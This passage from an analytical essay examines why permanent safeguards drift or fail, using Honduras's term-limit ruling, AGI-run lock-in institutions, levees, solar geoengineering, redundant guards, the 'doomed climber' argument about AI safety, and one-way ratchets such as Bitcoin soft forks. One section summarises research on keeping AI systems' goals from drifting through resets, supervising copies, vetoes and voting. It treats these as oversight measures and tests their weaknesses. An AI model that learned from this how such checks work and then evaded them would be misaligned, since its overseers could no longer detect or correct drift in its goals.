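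Landau and Sheppard (2015), in *The Honduran Constitutional Chamber's Decision Erasing Presidential Term Limits*, note that the political forces behind the ruling were the same ones that had removed Zelaya in the name of the limit. The ruling was therefore at least partly a result of political capture, and it gives little evidence of how fast a rule's meaning drifts when its keepers are honest. It does show how people can get rid of an unamendable rule without amending it. The text of Article 374 stayed the same, but the judges decided that it did not apply, and no one had the authority to overrule them.

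The judges had a point about 2009, though. No lawful procedure could change the limit, so anyone who wanted to change it had to replace the whole constitution, and the penalty gave Zelaya's opponents a pretext for removing him.

Landau, Dixon and Roznai examine whether a court should ever be able to hold part of an original constitution unconstitutional. The theory of a limited power lent to parliament does not easily justify such rulings, because it assumes that the original text comes from the people. The three nevertheless predict that such rulings will be the next trend in constitutional law worldwide.

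### Would an institution run by AI drift in the same way?

The first premise of the objection to permanent safeguards was that every safeguard has its own hazard rate. The most detailed case against that premise is Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that once AGI exists, people could build an institution that faithfully pursues almost any goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. One of their examples is enforcing a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction.

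They claim only that this will be possible, and say little about how likely anyone is to do it. They assume that the institution has no serious military or economic rival, and that developers can give an AI the intended goals. Nobody yet knows how to do that reliably, but they think the problem is solvable with enough time, partly because a dominant institution would be able to use slow and expensive methods.

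Finnveden and colleagues don't think the failures of past governments are strong evidence against such an institution, because their usual causes might disappear. A world government run by AI would have no foreign enemies, no ageing leaders and no soldiers who might refuse orders. The same reasoning applies to constitutions, since ambitious leaders, wars and coups account for most of the failures that Elkins and colleagues describe.

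It is uncertain how much difference this would make. Finnveden and colleagues cite Caplan on the importance of succession, but also an unpublished analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which found that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer. If the record of human institutions doesn't apply to AI, it also isn't evidence that an AI institution would last. There is no record of institutions run by AGI, so the argument that they would last has to rest on how they would work.

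### Copies, preserved minds and resets

Protecting the text of a rule is the easiest part. Computers can store several copies and correct any copy that differs from the majority. Suppose each copy of a binary digit has a 1% chance of a random error before the next check. With three copies, the chance that the majority is wrong is about 1 in 3,400, and with nine it is about 1 in 80 million. The same method works for calculations if several machines perform each step and pass on the most common answer. Keeping the copies in different places protects them against local disasters.

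If one copy were added every century, these errors would become rarer so quickly that their total over all future centuries would be finite. The text could therefore survive indefinitely, like the data on Eubanks's growing collection of hard drives, as long as the copies fail independently.

Preserving a rule's meaning is harder than preserving its text. Finnveden and colleagues point out that people can still read the Bible but can't ask its authors about dilemmas created by modern technology. An institution with AGI could preserve minds as well as texts. It might store detailed computer copies of the founders' brains, if that ever becomes possible. Otherwise it could store an AI that had spent a long time questioning the founders about how their rules should apply to difficult cases. Whenever a new case arose, the institution could start this mind afresh, explain the situation and ask for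 a ruling.

The AI systems that do the daily work still have to learn about the world, and learning might change their goals. This is more likely if their goals are mixed up with the rest of their thinking, as human values seem to be. Finnveden and colleagues propose frequently resetting these systems to a state the institution has already tested. If a job requires long experience, a less experienced copy could supervise the system and veto anything dangerous. For important decisions, the institution could run many copies of the original mind, give them the facts and arguments in different orders, and let them discuss the case and vote.

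Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, applies these ideas to a constitution. In its scenario, a dominant country, company or alliance trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to aim to enforce it. The dominant power then makes sure that every military and police robot obeys the constitution, stops anyone from building disloyal ones, and refers disputes to that AGI. It keeps copies of the AGI in many places and, as the working systems learn and change, reloads the original to check that they are still faithful. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

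He thinks such a constitution could operate indefinitely, and that two countries could enforce a treaty the same way if each could verify what the other's AI systems were trained to do. In Honduras, this arrangement would have sent the 2015 case to the people who wrote the 1982 constitution, who would presumably have upheld the limit. But whoever trains the AGI decides what it enforces, so this would not prevent someone from capturing the system at its founding.

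### How confident are they?

Finnveden and colleagues call their arguments solid for preserving information and for protecting a dominant institution from outside attack. They are less sure about giving AI systems the right goals and keeping those goals from drifting. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but admit they can't identify and exclude every possible source of drift. They still think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to.

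This argument does not have to be certain to weaken the claim that a permanent safeguard must eventually fail. Suppose "more likely than not" means a 60% chance that disastrous drift will never happen, and a 40% chance that the risk of it is 1% per century. The chance of avoiding it for 1,000 centuries is then about 60%, and it never falls below that however long the institution lasts.

Voting among copies of the same mind gives only limited help in preserving a rule's meaning. It protects well against independent errors, but if an argument misleads each copy with a probability of 60%, a majority of five copies will reach the wrong verdict 68% of the time, and a majority of 101 copies 98% of the time. Finnveden and colleagues recommend using voting only to correct drift that is effectively random. Copies of the same mind are likely to share its weaknesses, so many of their mistakes won't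 be random.

### Preserving the founders' mistakes

A method that preserves a rule perfectly also preserves whatever is wrong with it. Norway's 1814 constitution banned Jews from entering the country. If its writers had stored their minds and given them the final say, the ban might have lasted forever. Instead, Norwegians lifted it in 1851, and they gave all women the vote in 1913, long after everyone who had written the constitution had died. MacAskill worries that moral progress may depend on new generations that older ones cannot fully shape, and that people could lose this source of progress once they can choose their successors' values.

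Factual mistakes may matter even more for a safeguard against extinction. A group that tried to ban nuclear weapons in 1933 could not have mentioned plutonium, which nobody had discovered yet. Preserved minds are better than a text here, since someone could tell them about plutonium and ask what they would have wanted. The same minds could extend the rule about viruses to the self-copying machine.

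But a mind has to learn about the new world before it can judge it, and its values can drift as it learns. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several warning signs that could help distinguish drift from a sensible response to new information. The new judgement might plainly contradict the original values. A less informed copy of the mind, given a fair summary of the judgement, might insist that it breaks a rule the copy never wanted broken. Or the judgement might depend on something irrelevant, such as the order in which the copies heard the arguments.

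If a less informed copy disagrees with a better informed one, the better informed copy may have been corrupted, or the less informed copy may be wrong. A physicist in 1933 who heard a short summary of a plan to restrict certain metals might well have rejected it as pointless. Letting less informed copies veto the conclusions of better informed ones will make the institution safer from corruption but slower to recognise a danger that its founders didn't understand.

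Finnveden and colleagues describe what an institution might do if it valued stability above all else. It could refuse to consider any argument that made its systems disagree, and pick an option that was imperfect but clearly not catastrophic. It could ban whole areas of philosophy, or stop technological progress so that its rules never had to be applied to anything new. They are especially confident that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could do so while stagnating completely.

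They don't recommend this, and note that stagnation could prevent a civilisation from leaving Earth before the planet becomes uninhabitable. With a safeguard, the harm could come much sooner. The keepers can choose the clearly non-catastrophic option only if they can tell which one it is, and they may not be able to when they face a new kind of threat. An authority that had forbidden the research behind a vaccine would be in this position, even if it applied its rules perfectly.

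An institution could also outlive the people it protects. Finnveden and colleagues say that pandemics would not threaten an AI civilisation, since it would have no biological bodies and would not need humans. It could also use nuclear power to get through years of darkness after an asteroid impact. Neither advantage would help humans without a vaccine or food. If stagnation left people facing the natural risk Ord estimates, 0.01% per century, their chance of lasting a million years would be about 37%, even if their institution never drifted.

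The most stable institutions might also be the ones with the worst values. Finnveden and colleagues consider it possible that all institutions willing to think hard about ethics would end up behaving in much the same way, so that only those that refused could keep an arbitrary set of values. They also warn that the AI systems might matter morally, and that it would be seriously wrong to constantly reset and test human minds in this way.

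Finnveden and colleagues think it might be good for an institution to resist all change except through a few approved routes, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. It could also begin with enough stability to last a few decades and add more as people became surer of what they wanted. Either approach would have let the Norwegians lift their ban. But voters who can change anything can also abolish the safeguard, so it is no longer permanent. The founders could let voters change how a rule applies but not its purpose. Someone would then have to decide which changes affect the purpose, and would have much the same power as the judges in Honduras.

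## Why might a long-lasting safeguard fail suddenly and badly?

A safeguard can fail disastrously even if its original meaning survives and its keepers stay honest, because other things change while it works. People may settle closer to the danger, or the danger may build up out of sight. Neither change makes the safeguard more likely to fail, but both make a failure more harmful. A failure that would have been minor in the first century could be impossible to recover from by the fiftieth. Protections that looked separate may also all depend on the same machine or person.

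### Houses behind the levee

A levee is a bank that keeps a river off its flood plain. Engineers build it to hold back floods up to a certain height, and a higher flood pours over the top or breaks through. But most years are dry, so the land behind the levee looks safe and people build houses on it. Geographers call this the levee effect.

Georgic and Klaiber (2022), in *A Flood of Construction*, compared house-building in places that gained a levee with that in places that had none. New levees raised the rate of residential development by more than 50%. The effect lasted for decades, though it shrank over time.

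*Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2023) examined thousands of American levee systems and about 70 years of land-use records. It aligned the levees by year of construction and found that urban growth sped up more on the protected flood plains than in the surrounding counties, although in some counties growth slowed after the levee was built. The comparison with the county matters because a town may build a levee when it is already booming. Even so, some of the extra growth might have happened anyway if officials chose to protect land that developers already wanted.

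An effect of this size would not usually cancel the benefit of a levee. Suppose a town has 1,000 houses on a flood plain, adds ten a year, and has a 1% chance each year of a flood that destroys them all. A levee cuts the chance to 0.2%, and the town starts adding fifteen houses a year. After fifty years without a flood, the plain has 1,750 houses instead of 1,500. The average loss is then 3.5 houses a year with the levee and 15 without it. The levee would keep reducing the average loss until there were 7,500 houses behind it. Georgic and Klaiber also conclude that extra building may offset part of the benefit.

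But the average doesn't show how bad the worst flood is. If the town could recover from losing 1,600 houses but not from losing 1,750, the levee has raised the yearly chance of a ruinous flood from zero to 0.2%. Similarly, a safeguard could reduce the average harm from disasters while making an existential catastrophe more likely.

People behind a levee may also prepare less for floods, as Ding and colleagues note. The same could happen with a world agency that stopped every engineered epidemic for 300 years. Governments would have little reason to keep paying for isolation wards and spare vaccine factories. Laboratories might take on more dangerous work because they trusted the agency to catch mistakes. If the agency then missed one virus, that virus would spread through a population much less prepared than today's.

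Exposure behind a levee doesn't have to grow. Ding and colleagues think American laws and regulations may have gradually reversed the levee effect. But the levee then depends on a second safeguard, a limit on building, which has to last as long as the levee and which landowners have strong reasons to oppose.

### Cooling that must not stop suddenly

Solar geoengineering would hold back a threat that could keep growing, unlike a levee, whose river stays roughly the same size. In the version researchers discuss most, aircraft would spray particles into the stratosphere to reflect a little sunlight back into space. This would cool the planet without removing any greenhouse gas. If emissions continued, the particles would have to offset more warming every year. If the spraying stopped, the particles would fall out of the air within a few years and the warming they had offset would arrive quickly,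 an effect known as termination shock.

*Double Catastrophe* (Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra, 2013) cites computer simulations in which temperatures rise by about 2°C per decade after solar geoengineering stops, ten times the rate when the paper was written. For comparison, *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* (Parker and Irvine, 2018) gives a peak rate of about 0.2°C per decade if the world cuts emissions sharply and 0.5°C if emissions stay very high. It estimates that about half of the eventual warming after a shutdown would come in the first decade, so switching off about 4°C of cooling would raise temperatures by 2°C in ten years.

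Hardly anyone would choose this, but Baum and colleagues suggest that another catastrophe, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic, could stop the spraying by leaving nobody able to continue it. They imagine survivors of a pandemic living in isolated farming regions after trade has ended. Fertiliser and fuel run out, but people farmed by hand for most of the history of agriculture and could presumably do so again. Then temperatures start to rise by several degrees a decade. Conditions change so much from year to year that farmers don't know what to plant, and the scientists who could have advised them are probably gone. Even farmers who do know may not have the right crops.

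Baum and colleagues can't rule out human extinction in this case, but they call their account exploratory and say the survivors might instead adapt and rebuild. After a nuclear war, smoke from burning cities would cool the planet at first, but the survivors would then face rapid warming as both the smoke and the particles cleared.

A programme's durability can make its failure worse. A programme that one country or rich individual ran against everyone else's wishes might soon collapse, but by then it would probably not have hidden much warming. A programme with broad international support would fail less often, but it could run much longer and hide much more warming. Only an enormous disaster would end it, and the survivors of that disaster would be in the worst position to cope with the failure.

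### Would backups prevent the shock?

Parker and Irvine think termination shock is much less likely than most writers had assumed. It would happen only if the cooling were large and the spraying stopped suddenly and stayed off for many months. About 92% of the particles would still be in the air a month after spraying stopped, and the amount would take over eight months to halve, so people would have time to repair the system or start another one. Cooling of a few tenths of a degree could be stopped safely at any time.

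They recommend spreading the airfields around the world and keeping spare aircraft in several countries. They assume the equipment would cost about $50 billion and the spraying $12.5 billion a year, figures at the high end of published estimates. Restarting the system would cost the twenty largest economies more than 1% of their remaining output only if that output had already fallen by more than 90%. By comparison, the Second World War cut Europe's output by 21%. Money would therefore rarely be the obstacle, but a country that had lost most of its economy might run out of pilots or fuel, or lose its working government, before it ran out of money.

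In *The Panglossian politics of the geoclique*, the political theorist McKinnon replies that Parker and Irvine are far too optimistic about governments, which already fail to take climate measures they could easily afford. Keeping the system going for decades or centuries would require unprecedented trust among states and companies. And whoever owned a complete backup would have a motive to sabotage the existing system and take control of the world's temperature. Such sabotage is possible, but the saboteur would be gambling that its own backup worked. Parker and Irvine point out that the European Union, China and Russia have built their own satellite navigation systems, and none of them has destroyed the American one as a result.

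The two sides disagree less about the double catastrophe than they seem to. Parker and Irvine accept that backups would not help in a disaster that disabled every capable country, and that the shock could then make things much worse. They add that losing modern farming or medicine would do the same. That is true, but relying on farming and medicine doesn't build up a larger threat that arrives when they stop.

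The spraying can also be ended safely, but only slowly. Parker and Irvine would phase it out over fifty years for each degree of cooling, to keep warming at 0.2°C per decade. Phasing out 4°C of cooling would therefore take 200 years. If the chance of a disaster large enough to stop every operator were 0.1% a year, there would be an 18% chance of one during that time, although the shock would get smaller as the phase-out went on. A generation that wanted to end the safeguard would need eight more generations to keep it running. Countries that suffered from its side effects could not end it on their own either, and Parker and Irvine admit that a system this hard to stop is unjust in that respect.

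### Layers that fail together

Keeping backups is one example of using several layers of protection so that one can fail safely. Suppose three safeguards each have a 1% chance of failing in a given century. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. Now suppose there is also a 0.1% chance per century that a shared problem, such as a fault in software they all use, disables all three. The chance of losing all protection is then just over 0.1%, about a thousand times higher. Over 1,000 centuries, the chance of losing all protection at least once is 63%, compared with 0.1% if the failures are independent.

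As with Eubanks's hard drives, extra layers would hardly help against a shared cause. Making each layer ten times as reliable wouldn't help much either, so the only effective improvement is to make the shared fault rarer. Three layers with a shared fault are still about ten times safer than one layer alone, but founders may believe the risk is only one in a million. Testing each layer separately would reveal its 1% chance of failure but not the 0.1% chance of a shared fault, which would occur on average only once in a thousand centuries.

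McKinnon finds a similar weakness in geoengineering. If the aircraft came from China, the nozzles from Russia and the monitoring equipment from Canada, the system would look well spread out, but an earthquake in China could stop all of it.

Extra layers can also weaken the ones already there. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) warned in *Problem of Redundancy Problem* that this could increase the risk in three ways. One of the new guards might secretly work for the terrorists and defeat the others, so that they all fail from a shared cause. Each guard might take less care, trusting colleagues to notice an intruder. And managers who felt safer might take more risks, as people do behind a levee.

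Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, tested how much the second of these depends on the numbers assumed. In Scott Sagan's model, a single guard has a 75% chance of stopping an attack, and each extra guard lowers every guard's chance by 15 percentage points. Bunn tried two milder versions, in which each extra guard lowers every guard's chance by 15% or 5% of its previous value. The table shows the chance that at least one guard succeeds.

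| Guards | Each extra guard takes off 15 points | Each extra guard cuts the chance by 15% | Each extra guard cuts the chance by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Six guards are useless in the first version and almost perfect in the last. Bunn finds the first version implausible because many sites worldwide use large numbers of guards. More guards could also make each one braver. Some guards at American plants said they would probably run from an attack because they expected to be outgunned. Bunn suggests using mock attacks, which American nuclear sites already stage, to settle the question.

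Insiders are the more serious worry. If each guard has a 1% chance of being a traitor, there is a 5% chance of at least one among five guards and an 18% chance among twenty. Bunn replies that one traitor among twenty can do little in a gunfight, and that a larger force can make sure nobody does a critical job alone. That works if the traitor needs to overpower the others, but not if one person can open the door or switch off the alarm. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) used a computer simulation that supported two of Scott Sagan's three mechanisms, including the insider, but a simulation can show only that the logic holds under its own assumptions. The engineer Apostolakis thought this kind of redundancy had little relevance to nuclear security (*Redundancy and nuclear security*, 2004). Bunn notes that even Sagan never advised against more guards.

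### The doomed climber

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) make the more radical argument in *AI Safety* that a safeguard can do harm by working for a while. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, where a fall would break a few bones, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher before she fell, and the fall would then kill her, so it would be wrong to give it to her.

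They think efforts to make AI safe may be like the chalk. Their argument has four premises:

1. An AI safety failure is certain to happen at some point. They suggest counting as a failure any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at the first failure, because they postpone it while AI keeps improving.
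4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

It follows that they shouldn't adopt the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle to solve and leave its practical implications open. They also say the argument doesn't apply to most ordinary precautions. Sterilising a scalpel, for example, doesn't make scalpels more dangerous over time.

One response, which they call Optimism, rejects the first premise and says that safety might improve faster than the danger grows. They doubt this for three reasons. Safety depends on fallible people and devices, such as regulators, programmers and power switches, which limits how reliable it can be. Being precise is harder than causing damage, since hitting a target a tenth of the size can be more than ten times as difficult. And if people use AI to improve safety, its power to protect and its power to harm might stay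 evenly matched on average, but a single bad spell could still cause disaster.

Cappelen and colleagues' first reason amounts to the claim that the hazard rate can't fall below some level. If so, failure is certain eventually, just as it was with constant rates, but it could take a very long time, and people would live good lives in the meantime. Cappelen and colleagues consider whether such benefits could outweigh the final disaster and call the calculation too speculative to rely on, but it is no more speculative than the claim that failure is certain.

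Another response, Mitigation, is to accept that a failure will come and try to limit the damage, like putting a net under the climber. Cappelen and colleagues reply that the same fallible people would have to manage the mitigation, and that it can also delay the failure until AI is more powerful. But they grant that some measures both delay failure and limit its damage. Handles fixed to the rock would help the climber get higher, but she could also grab them as she fell, so the higher fall might do less harm.

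Cappelen and colleagues call the third response Holism, because it looks beyond the first failure. In one version, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. If the authorities can save only the village, they should, even though the first successful attack will then be fifteen times as deadly. Cappelen and colleagues answer that AI disasters don't follow a fixed schedule like this, since losing the village might lead the town to protect itself.

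An early accident is better than a late one only if it makes the late one less likely. Suppose an early AI accident would kill one million people and a late one 100 million. If the early accident were certain to make people stop or fix the problem for good, delaying it would be worth it only if the delay had more than a 99% chance of leading to lasting safety. But if the early accident had only a 30% chance of bringing lasting safety, the expected toll without the safeguard would be one million plus 70% of 100 million, or 71 million. Delay would then be better if it had more than a 29% chance of success.

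The main question is whether delay or an early accident is more likely to produce lasting improvement. Delay gives researchers time to find flaws and governments time to agree on rules, while an accident gives them a reason to do so. Cappelen and colleagues consider the hope that people will learn from failures, and reply that if safety makes one climb worse, it makes every climb worse. This doesn't follow, because what people do after one climb can change the next, and a climber with no chalk may fall many more times. Their third premise also doesn't apply to a pause in AI development, since a pause delays failure by keeping AI less powerful. They mention that their argument might support a ban on some kinds of AI research.

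The argument is strongest against measures that only hide problems. If a safety measure stops an AI system from making small, visible mistakes but leaves their cause in place, people lose the warnings and go on to build something more powerful. Something similar happens when aerosols hide warming while emissions continue.

### When is a failure worse than never having had the safeguard?

The failure of a safeguard can leave people worse off than if they had never had it. This happens when the safeguard has caused the threat to grow, or when people have given up other ways of coping. A levee makes people more exposed, and solar geoengineering can let the threat build up. Asteroid surveys do neither, because if the telescopes closed for a century, the asteroids would be no larger or more numerous, and people could start looking again. The speed of the failure also matters. Farmers might have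 time to adapt to 4°C of warming over 200 years but might not have time to adapt to 2°C in one decade.

A safeguard may still be worth having even where its failure would be worse, as with the levee. When extinction or the permanent loss of advanced civilisation is at stake, Baum and colleagues suggest comparing the chance that climate change alone causes such a loss with the chance that some other disaster does so only because the spraying stops. If the first is one in 10,000 and the second is one in 1,000, the spraying makes such a loss more likely, even though it would probably improve life for nearly everyone. They acknowledge that people suffering from severe warming might want to take the risk anyway.

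The balance can also change with age. Suppose a safeguard has a constant 0.3% chance of failing each century, and people quickly repair it after any failure they survive. At first almost every failure is a lapse, but as people come to depend on the safeguard, the share of failures that would be final rises by one percentage point each century. The chance of a final failure is about 0.17% in the first ten centuries and 2.9% in the ten centuries ending with the hundredth. The safeguard has become about seventeen times as dangerous without failing any more often. People could avoid most of this danger by limiting their dependence on the safeguard, or by phasing it out while a failure would still be survivable. If its founders made it impossible to remove, people could only limit their dependence.

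## What happens when a safeguard can only be tightened?

A one-way ratchet would let later generations strengthen a safeguard but not weaken it. People could extend the rule about deadly viruses to cover the self-copying machine, which a completely fixed rule would miss. Nobody could make the viruses legal again.

To define it exactly, let *P*ₜ be the set of actions that the safeguard permits after its *t*-th change. The safeguard is a one-way ratchet if, for every change,

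*P*ₜ₊₁ ⊆ *P*ₜ

which means that each new version permits nothing that the previous version forbade. Suppose generation *i* tolerates a set of actions *A*ᵢ and forbids everything else. After *n* generations the safeguard permits only

*P*₀ ∩ *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂ ∩ … ∩ *A*ₙ

If a safeguard can only be tightened, any generation can ban an action, and no later generation can make it legal again.

### Errors that nobody can undo

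A working ratchet would prevent later governments from dropping the safeguard, because neither a careless legislature nor a captor could loosen it. A captor might still disobey the safeguard or, like the judges in Honduras, declare it inapplicable, but we can assume for now that the ratchet works.

If a safeguard can only be tightened, a wrongful prohibition lasts as long as a good one. Suppose there is a 1% chance per century that people forbid something essential, such as the research behind a vaccine or the technology for deflecting an asteroid. The chance that this happens at least once in 100 centuries is about 63%.

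If people had a 20% chance of repealing a harmful ban in each century, they would still have a 63% chance of adopting one at some point. But it would last five centuries on average, so a harmful ban would be in force only about 5% of the time. Under the ratchet, a harmful ban would be in force an average of 37% of the time over the first 100 centuries, and that share would approach 100% afterward.

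People who can repeal harmful bans can also repeal needed ones. If people have a 1% chance per century of dropping a needed ban and a 20% chance per century of restoring it once dropped, the ban will be missing about 5% of the time. Under the ratchet, it would never be missing. As long as both dangers are small, the ratchet is safer in the long run only if going without a needed ban is more than about twenty times as dangerous per century as living under a harmful one.

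The 20% figure may be too hopeful for some bans. If people forbid a line of research, nobody does the research that would show the ban was a mistake, so they might take far longer than five centuries to correct it.

### How a captor could use a ratchet

Someone who takes control of a safeguard that can only be tightened can still use it to forbid things to other people. The keepers of a world agency for dangerous viruses could ban every laboratory except their own, and then ban anyone from publishing complaints about the agency. Both bans count as tightening because they give nobody a new permission. A dictator's decrees often end with his rule, but the next generation could not repeal these bans. The keepers could also force people to do something by forbidding every alternative.

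In the digital currency Bitcoin, each user's computer keeps a copy of the payment record. Participants called miners compete to add payments to the record in batches called blocks, and each computer rejects any block that breaks the rules in its software. In *Soft forks are safer than hard forks*, the developer Todd distinguishes two ways to change these rules. A soft fork adds rules, which makes some valid blocks invalid, while a hard fork removes rules, which makes some invalid blocks valid.

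Learn Me a Bitcoin gives the example of cutting the maximum size of a block from one megabyte to half a megabyte. Computers with the old software accept the smaller blocks, because they also satisfy the old limit. If most miners enforce the new limit, everyone stays on the same record, including people who never changed their software. If the limit were raised to two megabytes instead, computers with the old software would reject the larger blocks, and unless nearly everyone switched, there would be two conflicting records of who owned what. Loosening the rules is harder because of the way the computers check blocks, not because any clause forbids it. A change that allows blocks the old software rejects is called a hard fork. Bitcoin's creator made a few in the early days, but when Todd wrote, modern Bitcoin had never had an intentional one.

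One of the best-known rules limits how many coins each block can create, so that there will never be more than 21 million. Todd's *If soft forks are safer than hard forks, why not use them* describes how miners could get around this limit by only tightening the rules, without the hard fork that removing it would seem to require. They would add one rule that bans ordinary payments from blocks and another that requires every block to include a digital fingerprint of a block from a new system. The new system could have any rules, including an unlimited supply of coins. The old software would accept the empty blocks because its rules don't require blocks to contain payments, but its users could not spend their money until they installed the new software.

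Todd thinks nobody knows whether miners could impose such a change on unwilling users. It would depend on how many users sold their coins and left, an option people would not have under a worldwide safeguard.

A captor still needs enough control to make others follow the tighter rules. Ohm's *Reduced Data Temporary Softfork* (2025) proposed limiting the images and other non-payment data that people store in Bitcoin's record. The change required support from 55% of blocks. According to CVJ.CH's *Bitcoin-Spaltung durch BIP-110 friert nach zwei Blöcken ein* (2026), only 51 of 2,016 blocks signalled support in the last count before the deadline. The supporters went ahead anyway, and on 8 August 2026 their software began rejecting blocks that everyone else accepted, which cut them off from the main record. Murch's *BIP 110* (2026) reports that their separate record gained two blocks and stalled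 while the main one gained 134.

### Websites that could lock out their visitors

Web browsers once let individual sites make a smaller commitment of this kind. When a browser connects to a bank's website, it checks a certificate to make sure the site is genuine. Many organisations can issue certificates and browsers normally trust all of them, so an attacker has to deceive or break into only one. *Public Key Pinning Extension for HTTP* (Evans, Palmer and Sleevi, 2015) describes a remedy in which a site names, or "pins", certain cryptographic keys for a period it chooses. During that time, any browser that has received the pins refuses to connect unless the site uses one of those keys.

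A site could change or remove its pins only while it still had a pinned key. If it lost all of them, browsers would refuse the connection it needed to send a correction. An online shop that made this mistake would lose its returning customers until the pins expired. The standard discussed backup keys and limits on how long pins should last, so its designers had foreseen the problem. Because the pins expired, pinning was milder than a safeguard that can only be tightened, but losing returning customers for a few months could still ruin a business.

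Pinning also let an attacker with a false certificate block a site, even one whose owner had never used pinning. The attacker could pin the site to keys that only the attacker held, and visitors' browsers would then reject the real site. In *Intent To Deprecate And Remove*, Palmer (2017), who had helped write the standard, announced a plan to drop pinning from Google's browser, Chrome. He gave this risk as one of his reasons, though he knew of no confirmed case. He also cited a 2016 count that found only 375 of the million most popular sites using pinning. Chrome removed pinning in January 2019, and in *intent to unship*, Keeler (2019) explained that Firefox would follow because pinning had "proved to be too dangerous to use".

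Palmer recommended a system based on public logs of certificates, partly because it let site owners recover from their mistakes. Several people who replied to his announcement objected that a log reveals a false certificate only after someone has issued it, and that small sites may have nobody watching the logs. One of them thought such a standard needed at least five years before anyone could judge it. The browser makers were therefore accepting weaker protection against false certificates so that people could correct their errors. They had this choice only because they controlled the browsers and could end every site's commitment at once, which no one could do with a permanent safeguard.

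### Which direction is stricter?

A limit of half a megabyte is clearly stricter than a limit of one megabyte. Other changes forbid some actions and permit others, so neither version is simply stricter than the other. If a legislature wanted to lift a ban on a harmless virus and ban a deadly one instead, a strict ratchet would let it add the new ban but not lift the old one.

Whether a change tightens a safeguard also depends on whose actions the safeguard is meant to restrict. A law that lets the police search homes without a warrant gives the police more freedom and everyone else less privacy. Someone who wants surveillance to prevent an attack might call the law a tightening, while someone who fears the police would call it a loosening. The founders would have to choose in advance whose actions to restrict, and the keepers would then interpret that choice in each new case.

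This problem arose in American constitutional law with a ratchet for rights. The Fourteenth Amendment of 1868 requires states to give people due process and the equal protection of the laws, and its fifth section lets Congress enforce these guarantees. New York allowed only people who could read and write English to vote, which excluded many of its Puerto Rican residents. In 1965 Congress provided that nobody who had finished sixth grade in a Puerto Rican school taught in another language could be denied the vote for being unable to read or write English. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld this law 7–2 in *Katzenbach v. Morgan* (1966).

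In 1959 the Court had allowed states to use English literacy tests, and it had never found discrimination against Spanish speakers unconstitutional, according to *Katzenbach v. Morgan*, a set of excerpts for students (Gillman, Graber and Whittington, 2013). Congress therefore seemed to be deciding for itself what the Constitution required. Justice John Marshall Harlan, dissenting, asked why it could not use the same power to weaken rights that the Court had recognised. Justice William Brennan answered in the opinion's tenth footnote that Congress had no power to "restrict, abrogate, or dilute" the guarantees. Congress could extend rights but not reduce them below the level the Court had set, although it could presumably repeal its own extensions.

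The Human Life Bill of 1981 tested this idea. Eight years earlier, the Court had recognised a constitutional right to abortion in *Roe v. Wade*. The bill used Congress's enforcement power to declare that human life "shall be deemed to exist from conception" (the text appears in The Christian Science Monitor's *As legal scholars see it; Court, Congress, and the Human Life Statute*). Its supporters could present it as extending the right to life to more people, which the footnote allowed. Time's *The Battle over Abortion* describes how a lawyer named Galebach based the bill's legal theory on the Court's willingness to defer to Congress.

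But the bill would also have taken away a right women already had. One legal scholar, writing in The Christian Science Monitor, thought it might require every state to pass the most absolute anti-abortion laws. The bill would have stopped the lower federal courts from protecting abortion rights, according to The New York Review of Books. Robert Bork, a conservative lawyer who strongly disagreed with *Roe*, warned in Time that it would cause a constitutional crisis. Congress never passed it. Whether the bill extended or diluted rights depended on whether a fetus was a person, and Brennan's footnote contained no test for deciding that.

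The Court largely abandoned the ratchet in *City of Boerne v. Flores* (1997). A few years earlier, the Court had made it easier for laws to restrict religious practice, and Congress had responded with the Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 1993. When the town of Boerne, Texas, applied its rules on historic buildings and refused to let the archbishop of San Antonio enlarge a church, he challenged the refusal under the Act. The Court held, by six votes to three, that the Act could not bind states and towns. In the opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, it reasoned that Congress does not "enforce a constitutional right by changing what the right is". Otherwise, the Court argued, any temporary majority in Congress could change the Constitution without amending it.

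Congress may still pass laws to prevent or remedy violations, if they are proportionate to the harm, but it may not widen or narrow the rights themselves. Schmidt (2018), in *Section 5's Forgotten Years*, notes that the Court never fully embraced the idea that Congress helps define them. The Court therefore makes the final decision, and it can narrow rights as well as widen them, as it did when it overruled *Roe* in 2022. Jipping (2022), in *Can the Fourteenth Amendment Be Used to Protect Human Life Before Birth?*, argued that Congress could now define "person" to include the unborn, so the dispute of 1981 may return.

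### Slower loosening and temporary tightening

Some designs make a safeguard hard, but not impossible, to loosen. A legislature might need a two-thirds majority to remove a ban, and then a second vote ten years later to confirm the decision. Tightening could still take effect at once. A frightened or careless majority would rarely win both votes, and anyone who seized control of the legislature would have to keep it for ten years.

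Another design lets every tightening expire unless people renew it. Ohm's Bitcoin proposal would have lasted only a year, because permanent limits would "severely constrain future upgrades" and might have forced developers to make those upgrades through hard forks. It would also have exempted coins that people already held, so that the new rules could not make them unspendable. In *Boerne*, the Court objected, among other things, that the Religious Freedom Restoration Act had no termination date.

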